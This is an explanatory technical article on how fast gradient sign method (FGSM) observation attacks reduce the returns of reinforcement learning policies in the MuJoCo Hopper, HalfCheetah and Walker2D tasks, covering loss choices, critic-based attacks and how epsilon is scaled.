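# How FGSM observation attacks reduce the returns of reinforcement learning policies in MuJoCo locomotion

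## The robots, the policies and the attack

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step, a neural network called the policy receives a vector of measurements, the observation, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number, the reward. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. An observation attack alters the measurements that a trained policy receives, without changing the network or the environment. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is among the least computationally demanding ways to choose the alteration. It moves every number in the observation up or down by the same small amount, epsilon, using a gradient to find the direction predicted to do harm.

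How much return a policy loses under an FGSM observation attack depends on the robot and the rules of its task as well as on the attack itself.

### Three simulated robots

Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and researchers usually load them through Gymnasium, a Python library that the Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* dates the robot models to around 2012 and describes them as unrealistic compared with actual robots, though the tasks have become standard tests. A loss of return in Hopper is therefore evidence about policies and training methods, but only weak evidence about physical robots.

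Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot. Its action, as Farama Foundation's *Hopper* sets out, consists of three torques between −1 and 1, one for each hinge. The observation has 11 entries: the height of the torso in metres, four angles in radians, two linear velocities of the torso and four angular velocities. The default observation omits the horizontal position. Each step earns

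$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2,$$

where the 1 is a bonus for staying "healthy" (roughly, upright), $v_x$ is the forward speed over the step, and the last term is a small charge for large torques.

Walker2D adds a second leg to Hopper's figure. It has seven body parts, six torques and 17 observation entries, and uses the same reward formula as Hopper, according to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*. HalfCheetah is a running animal seen from the side, with front and back legs, and it also has six torques and 17 observation entries. Its reward is forward speed minus a torque penalty weighted a hundred times more heavily than Hopper's, with no bonus for staying upright, according to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*. Running backwards therefore earns negative reward.

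| | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation entries | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Action entries | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Reward per step | 1 + speed − 0.001 × squared torques | 1 + speed − 0.001 × squared torques | speed − 0.1 × squared torques |
| Time between actions | 0.008 s | 0.008 s | 0.05 s |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |
| Episode ends early when | torso height is 0.7 m or less, or torso angle leaves ±0.2 rad | torso height leaves 0.8–2.0 m, or torso angle leaves ±1 rad | never |

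The last row matters most for interpreting attack results. Gymnasium distinguishes termination, where the episode reaches a final state such as a fall, from truncation, where a time limit cuts it off (Farama Foundation, *Handling Time Limits*). Hopper and Walker2D episodes can end either way, but HalfCheetah episodes end only at the 1,000-step time limit, so a HalfCheetah that trips keeps gaining or losing reward until then.

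Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets*, report a mean return of 3,547.9 for an unattacked policy in Hopper. If its episodes ran to the limit, about 1,000 of that came from the bonus and the rest from an average speed of about 2.5 metres per second. If an attack made this robot fall at step 100, the episode would end with a return near 355, a loss of 90%, even if the first 99 steps were flawless. In HalfCheetah, the same stumble would reduce the return only by the reward missed while the robot recovered. However, HalfCheetah returns can fall below zero. Full-strength torques subtract 0.6 per step, so a robot that applies them for a whole episode without moving forward ends with a return of −600. Equal percentage losses in the two tasks therefore do not imply that the attack disturbed the two policies equally.

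Hopper's limits are also much tighter than Walker2D's. Hopper is allowed to lean only 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, compared with 57 degrees for Walker2D, so a Hopper policy has little room to recover from one bad action.

Published returns come from different versions of these tasks. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2D, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, while version 5 gives both feet 1.9. Because the robot differs slightly between versions 4 and 5, attacked and unattacked returns should be compared within a single version.

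### Policies and critics

Many training algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate future return. The critic comes in two forms, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. $V(s)$ is the expected return from following the policy from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Both normally discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, but evaluations of finished policies usually sum rewards without discounting.

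Three algorithms recur in the attack literature.

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a policy that outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions, and it learns a critic of the form $V$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it and tested it on all three robots with a small network, two hidden layers of 64 units.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) also trains a Gaussian policy, but networks produce both the mean and the spread, as Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, describe, and a tanh function then squashes the sampled action into the range −1 to 1, a step that *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers.
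- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a deterministic policy, which outputs one action for each observation and learns to choose the action that its $Q$ critic rates highest.

These differences affect the attack. In the common PPO set-up, the spread of the Gaussian does not depend on the observation, so a false observation can shift only the centre of the distribution. In SAC, it can also widen or narrow the distribution. A DDPG policy does not output action probabilities, so the attacker cannot use a loss that needs them. SAC and DDPG already train a $Q$ critic that the attacker can use, but for PPO the attacker has to train one.

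### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM began as an attack on image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted to explain why tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture make a network misclassify it, and they started with a linear model. Such a model computes a score $w^\top x$ from an input $x$ and weights $w$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed epsilon in size, the largest possible increase comes from pushing every entry by the full epsilon in the direction of its own weight:

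$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, because changes that are each too small to notice add up across the inputs.

A neural network is not linear, but a straight-line approximation may hold close to a given input. Write $J(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$. For a small perturbation,

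$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y).$$

The gradient now plays the part that $w$ played before, and the same reasoning gives the FGSM formula:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but the derivative is taken with respect to the input and the weights stay fixed. The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so an input with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 10.

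On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an epsilon of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the limit does more damage. For deep networks it is an approximation, and its accuracy is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear explanation by finding that the path to an adversarial image crosses many of the regions within which a network is linear. The method can still work when that explanation fails, but a full step of epsilon may not do the harm predicted by the gradient at its starting point, so the effect on return has to be measured by running the attack.

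Another reason not to carry expectations over from images is that, in the linear model, FGSM has less advantage over random noise when there are fewer inputs. Random changes of size epsilon partly cancel, so with weights of equal size their typical effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, while FGSM's grows with $n$. FGSM's effect is therefore larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. This factor is 168 for a game-playing policy that takes in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, but 3.3 for Hopper's 11 entries and 4.1 for the 17 entries of the other two robots. Real networks will depart from these figures, but a locomotion policy has far fewer inputs over which small changes can add up, so a test with random noise of the same size is more informative for it than for an image policy.

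### From classifiers to policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to use such perturbations against trained reinforcement learning policies at test time, on Atari games. Unlike a classifier's labeled images, a policy's observations do not come with correct answers, so Huang et al. assumed that the policy performs well and treated the action it rates highest as the correct label.

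A locomotion policy has no finite list of actions to rate, so the loss needs another definition. ul Abdeen and Jin (2025), in *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, who attacked PPO policies on all three robots, used the negative log-probability of the chosen action, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version that lowers the critic's estimate instead. Whatever the loss, the attack on an observation $s_t$ at time $t$ has the same form:

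$$\hat{s}_t = s_t + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s_t} J(\theta, s_t)\big).$$

### What the attacker may change

The attacker in these experiments can alter only the observation, not the robot's true position and velocity, the laws of motion or the reward function. If the robot falls, it is because the policy chose torques suited to a slightly different posture.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this arrangement its formal version, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, its rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Zhang and colleagues add a set $B(s)$ for every state $s$, which contains the observations that an adversary may substitute for the true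 one. The adversary is a function $\nu$ that picks $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$. The policy $\pi$ then draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, while the environment still moves on from $s$. In their MuJoCo experiments $B(s)$ is a box around the observation:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every entry } i\}.$$

FGSM always picks a corner of this box, apart from entries whose derivative is exactly zero.

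Two older frameworks are similar but do not fit observation attacks. In a robust Markov decision process, an opponent can change the transition probabilities, which suits uncertainty about mass or friction. In a partially observable Markov decision process, each state produces observations with fixed probabilities, so the framework cannot represent an adversary that picks the worst observation.

In the formal version, a fixed policy and a fixed adversary combine into a single policy that acts in the original task. The return under attack is therefore the ordinary return of this combined policy, which is usually worse than the original. The strongest adversary is the function $\nu$ that makes this return lowest. FGSM is one possible $\nu$, so apart from sampling error, the return measured under FGSM is at least as high as the return against the strongest adversary within the same box.

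Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. The drop in discounted value is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the action distributions for a true and a permitted observation. Total variation distance is the biggest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The constant is $2[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest possible reward in absolute terms. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is roughly 19,800 times the largest reward, while the value itself always lies between −100 and 100 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities move by less than about one percentage point. It explains why defences are designed to keep a policy's actions steady under small perturbations, but it is far too loose to predict a measured loss.

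Basic FGSM is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs the policy's weights. The attacker must also be able to alter the observations before the policy reads them. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) reports that FGSM runs fast enough for real-time use against a PPO policy in Walker2D, but needs write access to the agent's memory. An intruder with that access could probably overwrite the torques directly. It is more natural to treat the adversary as a model of worst-case sensor error, an interpretation that Zhang and colleagues also offer.

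### One time step under attack

Take Hopper with an epsilon of 0.05, applied to the raw observation for simplicity.

1. The simulator holds the true state. Say the torso is 1.25 metres high and leans by 0.02 radians.
2. The attacker feeds the true observation to a copy of the policy, computes the loss and takes its gradient with respect to the 11 entries. Suppose the derivative is 3.1 for height and −0.002 for the lean.
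3. Only the signs count. The height entry becomes 1.30 and the lean becomes −0.03, so the torso now appears to tilt the other way. The remaining nine entries shift by 0.05 as well.
4. The policy receives the altered vector and outputs three torques.
5. MuJoCo applies these torques to the true body for four simulation steps of 0.002 seconds each. The reward depends on the distance the torso really moved and on the torques, and the episode ends only if the true height or the true lean has left its permitted range.

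The attack perturbs the true observation anew at each step, so no entry is ever wrong by more than 0.05. The effects on the robot's body still accumulate, because each badly chosen torque changes the posture in which the robot starts the next step.

A constant error in a single observation entry can be enough to sharply reduce a policy's return. Chen and colleagues added a constant to one Hopper entry at a time, without using a gradient, and averaged the return over 20 episodes. Adding 0.4 to the angular velocity of the torso cut the return from 3,547.9 to 414.6. Adding 0.4 to the torso angle had no measurable effect, with a return of 3,583.8. FGSM changes both entries by the same epsilon, so much of the harm it does to a policy like this one may come from changes to a few sensitive entries.

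Gradient attacks like FGSM also account for only the current time step, not the long-term objective (*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). FGSM therefore does not time its perturbations for when the robot is in mid-air and least able to recover.

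## Choosing the loss whose gradient the attack follows

Locomotion tasks have no correct labels, so whoever tests a policy has to choose the loss that FGSM increases or decreases. If that loss has little to do with the policy's return, FGSM still changes almost every observation entry by the full epsilon, but the robot may keep walking.

### A linear policy worked by hand

Take a policy with two observation entries and one torque,

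$$a = 2s_1 - 0.5s_2,$$

and an epsilon of 0.1. To raise the torque as far as possible, the attacker raises $s_1$ by 0.1 and lowers $s_2$ by 0.1. The first change adds 0.2 and the second adds 0.05, for a total of 0.25. FGSM finds this perturbation at once, because the derivatives of the torque are the weights themselves. Reversing both signs lowers the torque by 0.25, and no perturbation within the limit moves it further in either direction.

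If the attacker instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin, the torque shifts by 0.25, 0.15, −0.15 or −0.25, with equal probability. The root mean square shift is $0.1\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 0.21, so using the gradient makes the shift only about 1.2 times larger.

For a linear policy with $n$ entries and weights $w_i$, the ratio of the FGSM shift to the typical random shift is

$$\frac{\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|}{\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}} \le \sqrt{n}.$$

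This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the two sides are equal only if all the weights have the same size. The square-root factor given earlier for equal weights is therefore the maximum, about 3.3 for Hopper's 11 entries and 4.1 for the 17 entries of HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Uneven weights lower the ratio, for example to 1.9 with one weight of 1 and ten of 0.1. Chen and colleagues tested a Hopper policy that collapsed when one entry was wrong but tolerated the same error in another, which suggests that the weights of real policies can be quite uneven.

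The ceiling also depends on the kind of noise. Uniform noise between −epsilon and epsilon has a root mean square $\sqrt{3}$ times smaller than that of random signs, which raises the ceilings to 5.7 and 7.1. Random signs are the stricter comparison because, like FGSM, they change every entry by the full epsilon.

These ratios describe how much the attack changes one torque in one time step. They do not apply to returns, because a slightly larger error in torque may make no difference to a Hopper episode or may end it with a fall.

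### Five candidate losses

The linear example leaves out the hardest part of choosing a loss, which is deciding whether to raise or lower the torque. Hopper has three torques and the other two robots have six. An attacker can therefore push the action in many directions, some of them harmless, and the loss determines which one the attack follows.

The true observation is $s$, and the false one is $\hat{s}$. $\mu(s)$ is the mean action of a Gaussian policy, or the only action of a deterministic one. The main candidate losses follow.

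| Loss | Formula | FGSM moves it | Networks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability of the chosen action $a$ | $-\log \pi(a \mid \hat{s})$ | up | policy |
| Distance from the original action | $\lVert \mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s) \rVert^2$ | up | policy |
| Distance to a target action $a'$ | $\lVert \mu(\hat{s}) - a' \rVert^2$ | down | policy |
| State value | $V(\hat{s})$ | down | $V$ critic |
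| Action value in the true state | $Q(s, \mu(\hat{s}))$ | down | policy and $Q$ critic |

In each case, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat{s}$, normally at $\hat{s} = s$. The attacker then shifts each entry of the observation by epsilon in the direction of the gradient's sign to increase the loss, or in the opposite direction to decrease it.

### When the log-probability gradient vanishes

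The negative log-probability of the chosen action is the loss most similar to the classifier's. Ul Abdeen and Jin use it because raising it lowers the policy's confidence in that action, which may lead the policy to choose a worse one. It requires only the policy and can be computed for any policy that outputs a distribution, but it can fail when that distribution is Gaussian.

Let the policy have mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the observation, as in the common PPO set-up. Then

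$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a - \mu(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu(s)) + \text{constant}.$$

Let $M$ be the matrix of derivatives of $\mu$, with one row per torque and one column per observation entry. Holding $a$ fixed and differentiating with respect to $s$ gives

$$\nabla_s\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] = -M^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu(s)).$$

If the chosen action is the mean, the last bracket is zero and so is the whole gradient, because a Gaussian density has zero slope at its mean. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the observation unchanged.

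Testers can easily make this mistake because they often turn off the policy's random sampling during evaluation and use the mean action. The return under attack then equals the ordinary return, so the policy looks perfectly robust. Rounding can hide the problem. If the software stores the action at lower precision before computing the loss, $a - \mu(s)$ may be a tiny number instead of zero, and the sign function turns it into a full step of epsilon in a direction that depends on rounding error.

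Clipping can also hide the zero-gradient problem. A PPO policy's mean torque can exceed the permitted maximum of 1, for example at 1.3, and the software then executes a torque of 1. If the attacker uses this clipped value as the chosen action, the gradient is no longer zero. But increasing the loss pushes the mean further above 1, for example to 1.5, and the executed torque is still 1 after clipping. Any harm comes from incidental changes to the other torques.

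With a sampled action, the gradient is almost never zero. Write the sample as $a = \mu(s) + \Sigma^{1/2} z$, where $z$ is a vector of standard normal noise. The gradient becomes

$$-M^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} z.$$

The gradient's direction now depends on the noise draw $z$. Replacing $z$ with $-z$ reverses every sign in the perturbation, and the gradient averages to zero over many draws.

At the observation (0.3, 0.4), the linear policy's mean torque is 0.4. If the sampled torque is 0.5, FGSM moves the mean away from it by changing the observation to (0.2, 0.5), which lowers the mean to 0.15. If the sample is 0.3, FGSM changes the observation to (0.4, 0.3), and the mean rises to 0.65. The shift has the maximum size of 0.25 in both cases, but its direction is random because the sampled torque is equally likely to fall above or below the mean.

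Pushing the action in a random direction at each step probably weakens the attack over a whole episode. Ten pushes of 0.25 in the same direction add up to 2.5, while ten in random directions typically add up to about 0.8. Hopper takes 125 actions per second, so the body's mass smooths out torque errors that keep changing sign.

ul Abdeen and Jin define their loss for "the chosen action" without specifying whether it is the sample or the mean. Their attack cut returns sharply, which a zero gradient could not have done, so the action was probably a sample. Anyone repeating the test needs to record which one they used.

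SAC differs because its policy's standard deviation depends on the observation. At the mean action, the quadratic term still contributes nothing to the gradient, but the normalising term of the Gaussian does, so the gradient of the loss is the gradient of $\sum_i \log \sigma_i(s)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of action entry $i$ before the tanh function. Raising the loss therefore widens the distribution. If the evaluation executes the mean action, this widening does not affect the action, which changes only because the same perturbation also happens to move the mean.

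*Rethinking Adversarial Attacks* is one attempt to remove the dependence on a single sample. In full, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) argues that the gradient for one sampled action reflects only a local weakness of the policy. It proposes maximising the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how little two distributions overlap, between the action distributions for the true and the false observation. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, this distance is

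$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)).$$

The formula no longer includes the noise draw, but it is now a distance from the original action, and distances have their own zero-gradient problem.

### Random starts and target actions

A loss that measures distance from the original action is never negative, and it is zero at the true observation. The true observation is therefore a minimum, where the gradient is zero, as Zhang and colleagues point out for the Gaussian case. So plain FGSM on this loss leaves the observation unchanged for both deterministic and Gaussian policies.

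One remedy is to compute the gradient slightly away from the true observation. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, use a method called power iteration. They draw a random direction $d$, scale it by a very small number $\xi$ such as 0.001, and take the gradient of the distance $R$ there. With one iteration, the false observation is

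$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla R(s + \xi d)\big).$$

This is FGSM with a random start. Near the true observation, the gradient is approximately $\xi M^\top \Sigma^{-1} M d$, which is non-zero for almost every $d$ as long as the policy responds to its observation at all. In the linear example, the gradient is a multiple of the weight vector, so the torque shifts by the full 0.25. The random start determines only whether the torque shifts up or down.

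The usual alternative is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes several gradient steps and adds random noise to each. Andam and colleagues found an error in the original code for a defence that uses this search during training. The code shrank the noise too much when epsilon was small, so the search barely moved from the point where the gradient is zero. Most later codebases have the same error. In the team's comparison, a single power iteration came closer than ten Langevin steps to the upper bound on the distance. The error mainly affects early training, when epsilon is growing from zero, but a tester who reuses the code for an attack should check the noise term.

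A random start does not guarantee a strong perturbation. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) ran seven-step searches from 50 random points around each of 50,000 states and compared the resulting action distributions. Midway through training, different starts could produce quite different distributions, but large differences were rare once its robust training method had converged. A tester can draw several starts and keep the one with the largest loss, though this takes one extra gradient per start.

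The other remedy is to replace the original action with a target. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* includes a version, labelled FGM_C, that draws each entry of the target $a'$ uniformly from within 0.00005 of the original action and moves the observation so that the policy's output approaches it. Written with signs, the step is

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(M^\top (a' - \mu(s))\big).$$

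The tiny offset is enough because the sign function discards its size. The original instead scales the gradient to a fixed Euclidean length, which also discards the size. Apart from the shape of the noise, this attack is the same as the sampled-action attack, because both multiply $M^\top$ by a random vector of torques. FGM_C finds observation changes that affect the action, but it uses no information about which actions are bad.

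The attacker can also choose the target action deliberately. Andam and colleagues describe an attack in which a second network, trained to reduce the return, picks a harmful action at each time step, and targeted FGSM pushes the policy towards it. This attack needs a separate training run to find harmful actions and uses the gradient only to reach them.

### Making the worst action more likely

An attack with a random target or a log-probability loss only moves the policy away from the action it would have taken. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue that this is the wrong goal, because some incorrect actions are much worse than others, whereas a misclassified image is wrong whichever incorrect label it receives. They define an attack as a perturbation that makes the policy more likely to take the worst action, the one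 with the lowest $Q$ in the current state.

Suppose a policy has three actions, worth 100, 98 and 10 in future return, and takes them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. One attack changes the probabilities to 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. This lowers the expected value only from 98.9 to 98.1, because the lost probability goes to an action that is nearly as good. A second attack changes the original probabilities to 0.60, 0.09 and 0.31. It takes less probability from the best action but gives it to the worst one, so the expected value falls to 71.9.

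Huang and colleagues' loss for Atari games, which lowers the probability of the best action, would prefer the first attack. Pattanaik and colleagues instead minimise

$$J(s) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s),$$

where $a_w$ is the worst action. Lowering this loss raises the probability of $a_w$ by definition. They make a similar objection to a loss that Mandlekar and colleagues used for continuous actions, the squared size of the action. Minimising it amounts to setting a target of zero torque, which may or may not be harmful. In HalfCheetah, weaker torques even reduce the charge that the reward function makes for them.

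Locomotion policies have no finite list of actions from which an attacker could pick the worst, so Pattanaik and colleagues use the critic directly when they attack DDPG.

1. Compute the gradient of the critic's $Q$ with respect to the observation and scale it to unit length.
2. Draw a number of random step lengths and move the observation against the gradient by each of them.
3. Feed each false observation to the policy and have the critic rate the resulting action in the true state.
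4. Keep the false observation whose action has the lowest rating.

FGSM would replace steps 2 to 4 with one full-size step.

Pattanaik and colleagues compared attacks of this kind on cart-pole and mountain car, two small control problems with discrete actions. Their gradient attack reduced returns the most. Their noise attack, which tried several random draws and kept the one that the critic rated lowest, came second, ahead of Huang and colleagues' attack. This is decent evidence that aiming for bad actions makes an attack stronger, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the gradient and noise attacks also chose among many candidates. A version of the gradient attack that took the same number of steps without choosing among candidates did worse than the noise attack. Much of the advantage may therefore come from checking candidates with the critic.

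### Why lowering V at a false observation can miss

The gradient in step 1 has two parts. With $\mu(s)$ for the action that the DDPG policy chooses and $M$ for its matrix of derivatives, Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient is

$$\nabla_s\big[Q(s, \mu(s))\big] = \nabla_s Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} + M^\top \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}.$$

The first term describes what would happen if the robot were really in a different state, which an observation attack cannot bring about. The second describes how a changed observation alters the action and how that action changes the return. Zhang and colleagues call including the first term a "glitch" and found the attack more successful when they always gave the critic the true state.

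For a deterministic policy, $Q(s, \mu(s))$ is by definition the state value $V(s)$. The uncorrected gradient is therefore simply the gradient of $V$, and the attack has the same flaw as one that lowers $V$ openly:

$$\hat{s} = s - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s V(s)\big).$$

This loss is popular for PPO because PPO already trains a $V$ critic. However, as Zhang and colleagues explain, $V(\hat{s})$ is the value of being in the false state, while the attacker needs the value of taking the action $\mu(\hat{s})$ in the true state.

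Suppose a Hopper robot is upright and moving well. An observation with a lower forward speed has a lower $V$, since a slower robot earns less over the next few steps. If the policy applies much the same torques at both speeds, the attack lowers $V$ but the robot keeps hopping as before. An observation with a dangerous forward lean also has a low $V$. The policy will correct a lean that does not exist, which may well make the robot fall. Because the loss does not include the policy network, it can be just as low for the harmless observation as for the harmful one.

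The linear policy illustrates this. If $V = s_1 + s_2$, an attack that lowers $V$ lowers both entries by 0.1, which shifts the torque by $-0.2 + 0.05 = -0.15$, smaller in size than the maximum of 0.25. If $V = s_1 - s_2$, the attack lowers $s_1$ and raises $s_2$, which shifts the torque by $-0.2 - 0.05 = -0.25$. If a slightly lower torque is better in the current state, both attacks help the robot.

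*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* used a loss based on $V$ to attack PPO in Walker2D and Humanoid. It acknowledges that a lower $V$ need not lead to a worse action, and reports that the attacks needed an epsilon of at least 0.2 to be effective. In Zhang and colleagues' Walker2D test, a multi-step attack on $V$ reduced the return of an undefended PPO policy less than random noise did. A small drop in return under a $V$ attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy is robust.

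### Passing the critic's gradient back through the policy

Freezing the critic's state input corrects the error. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls its version FGM_QAC and uses it against a SAC policy in HalfCheetah. In sign form, it is

$$\hat{s} = s - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat{s}}\, Q(s, \mu(\hat{s}))\big|_{\hat{s}=s}\big) = s - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(M^\top \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\big).$$

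The attack computes its gradient by backpropagating through the critic and then the policy. The critic gives $\nabla_a Q$, the direction in which each torque should change to raise the return. The policy gives $M$, which converts changes in torque into changes in the observation. The minus sign reverses the direction so that the attack lowers the return.

This is the only one of the five losses that accounts for both the policy's response and its consequences. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) separate two sources of vulnerability: policies that react too strongly to small changes in input, and tasks in which some situations are inherently risky. Their example is a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. On the narrow bridge, a distance loss scores a small step sideways the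 same as an equally small step forwards, but an accurate critic rates the sideways step far lower because it is fatal.

The critic loss also has a theoretical justification. If $Q$ is exact and the false observation never leads to an action with a higher $Q$ than the original action in any state, then the policy improvement theorem, applied in reverse, implies that the attack cannot increase the expected discounted return from any state. The other four losses have no such guarantee. A full FGSM step can overshoot and fail to lower $Q$, but the tester can check for this by computing $Q(s, \mu(\hat{s}))$ after the step.

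Even an exact $Q$ does not account for later perturbations, because it measures the return if the policy receives true observations from the next step onwards. $Q$ therefore underestimates the harm from an action that does little damage by itself but leaves the robot exposed to the next perturbation.

In practice, critics are far from exact. Zhang and colleagues note that the attack fails if the critic has learned poorly, or if its output jumps around when the action changes slightly, because its gradient then gives no useful direction. The critic is also a by-product of training that the finished policy never uses, so two policies that behave identically can have critics of different quality. A tester would then measure different losses of return for the same behaviour.

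The critic's gradient is also less reliable when the policy fits its critic well. DDPG trains its policy to choose the action that the critic rates highest. If it succeeds and that action lies inside the torque limits, the action is at a peak of $Q$, where $\nabla_a Q$ is zero. In a real network, the gradient will be small but not exactly zero. Leftover training error may then determine its signs, and FGSM will still take a full step. Starting from a random point helps here too, because $Q$ slopes downwards on every side of a peak.

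SAC requires further choices because its policy is stochastic, its objective includes an entropy bonus, and it trains two $Q$ networks. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) passes the gradient through the mean action, ignores the bonus and averages the two critics. Its attack takes five gradient steps from a random start, so it is not FGSM, but these three choices also apply to a one-step attack.

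PPO has no $Q$ critic, so the attacker must train one. Zhang and colleagues do this by running the fixed policy, recording each state, action and reward together with the next state $s'$ and action $a'$, and minimising

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\big]^2.$$

The first sum fits the value of each action to the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the next step. This is Sarsa, a standard way to estimate $Q$ for a given policy. The second sum, with weight $\lambda$, penalises large changes in $Q$ within a small box $B(a_i)$ around each recorded action. Without this penalty, the critic may fit the recorded values well but still have erratic slopes between them, which matters because FGSM uses only the slopes.

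## Setting and scaling the attack strength

An epsilon can't be interpreted without knowing its units. A Hopper observation contains values in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, and FGSM changes all 11 entries by the same amount. An epsilon of 0.5 can therefore be a huge error in one entry and a trivial one in another. It can also represent very different errors in two papers that both report it.

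### Raw, normalised and 0-to-1 units

When epsilon is in raw units, the attacker adds it to the simulator's outputs, so the torso height changes by epsilon metres and a joint velocity by epsilon radians per second.

In normalised units, the attacker adds epsilon after the software has subtracted the running mean from each entry and divided the result by the running standard deviation. Epsilon then counts standard deviations. If entry $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the conversion is

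$$\epsilon_{\text{raw},\,i} = \sigma_i\,\epsilon_{\text{normalised}}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose a Hopper's torso height has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and one of its joint velocities has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second.

| Attack | Change in torso height | Change in joint velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075, normalised | 0.0075 m | 0.15 rad/s |
| 0.5, normalised | 0.05 m | 1 rad/s |
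| 0.075, raw | 0.075 m (0.75 standard deviations) | 0.075 rad/s (0.04 standard deviations) |
| 0.5, raw | 0.5 m (5 standard deviations) | 0.5 rad/s (0.25 standard deviations) |

The raw attack perturbs the height by 20 times as many standard deviations as the velocity, while the normalised attack shifts both by the same number. No single factor converts one attack into the other, so a reader needs the standard deviations of all 11 observation entries to do the conversion.

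A Hopper episode ends when the torso angle leaves ±0.2 radians, so the angle's standard deviation cannot be much above 0.2 radians, and it would reach that value only if the robot spent half its time at each limit. A normalised epsilon of 0.075 therefore shifts the apparent torso angle by at most about 0.015 radians, which is less than one degree.

The choice of units does not affect the direction in which FGSM pushes an entry. Writing $z_i$ for the normalised entry, the chain rule gives

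$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i},$$

and because $\sigma_i$ is positive, the two derivatives have the same sign. A tester can therefore compute the gradient on either side of the normalisation step, as long as the size of the step is right for that side.

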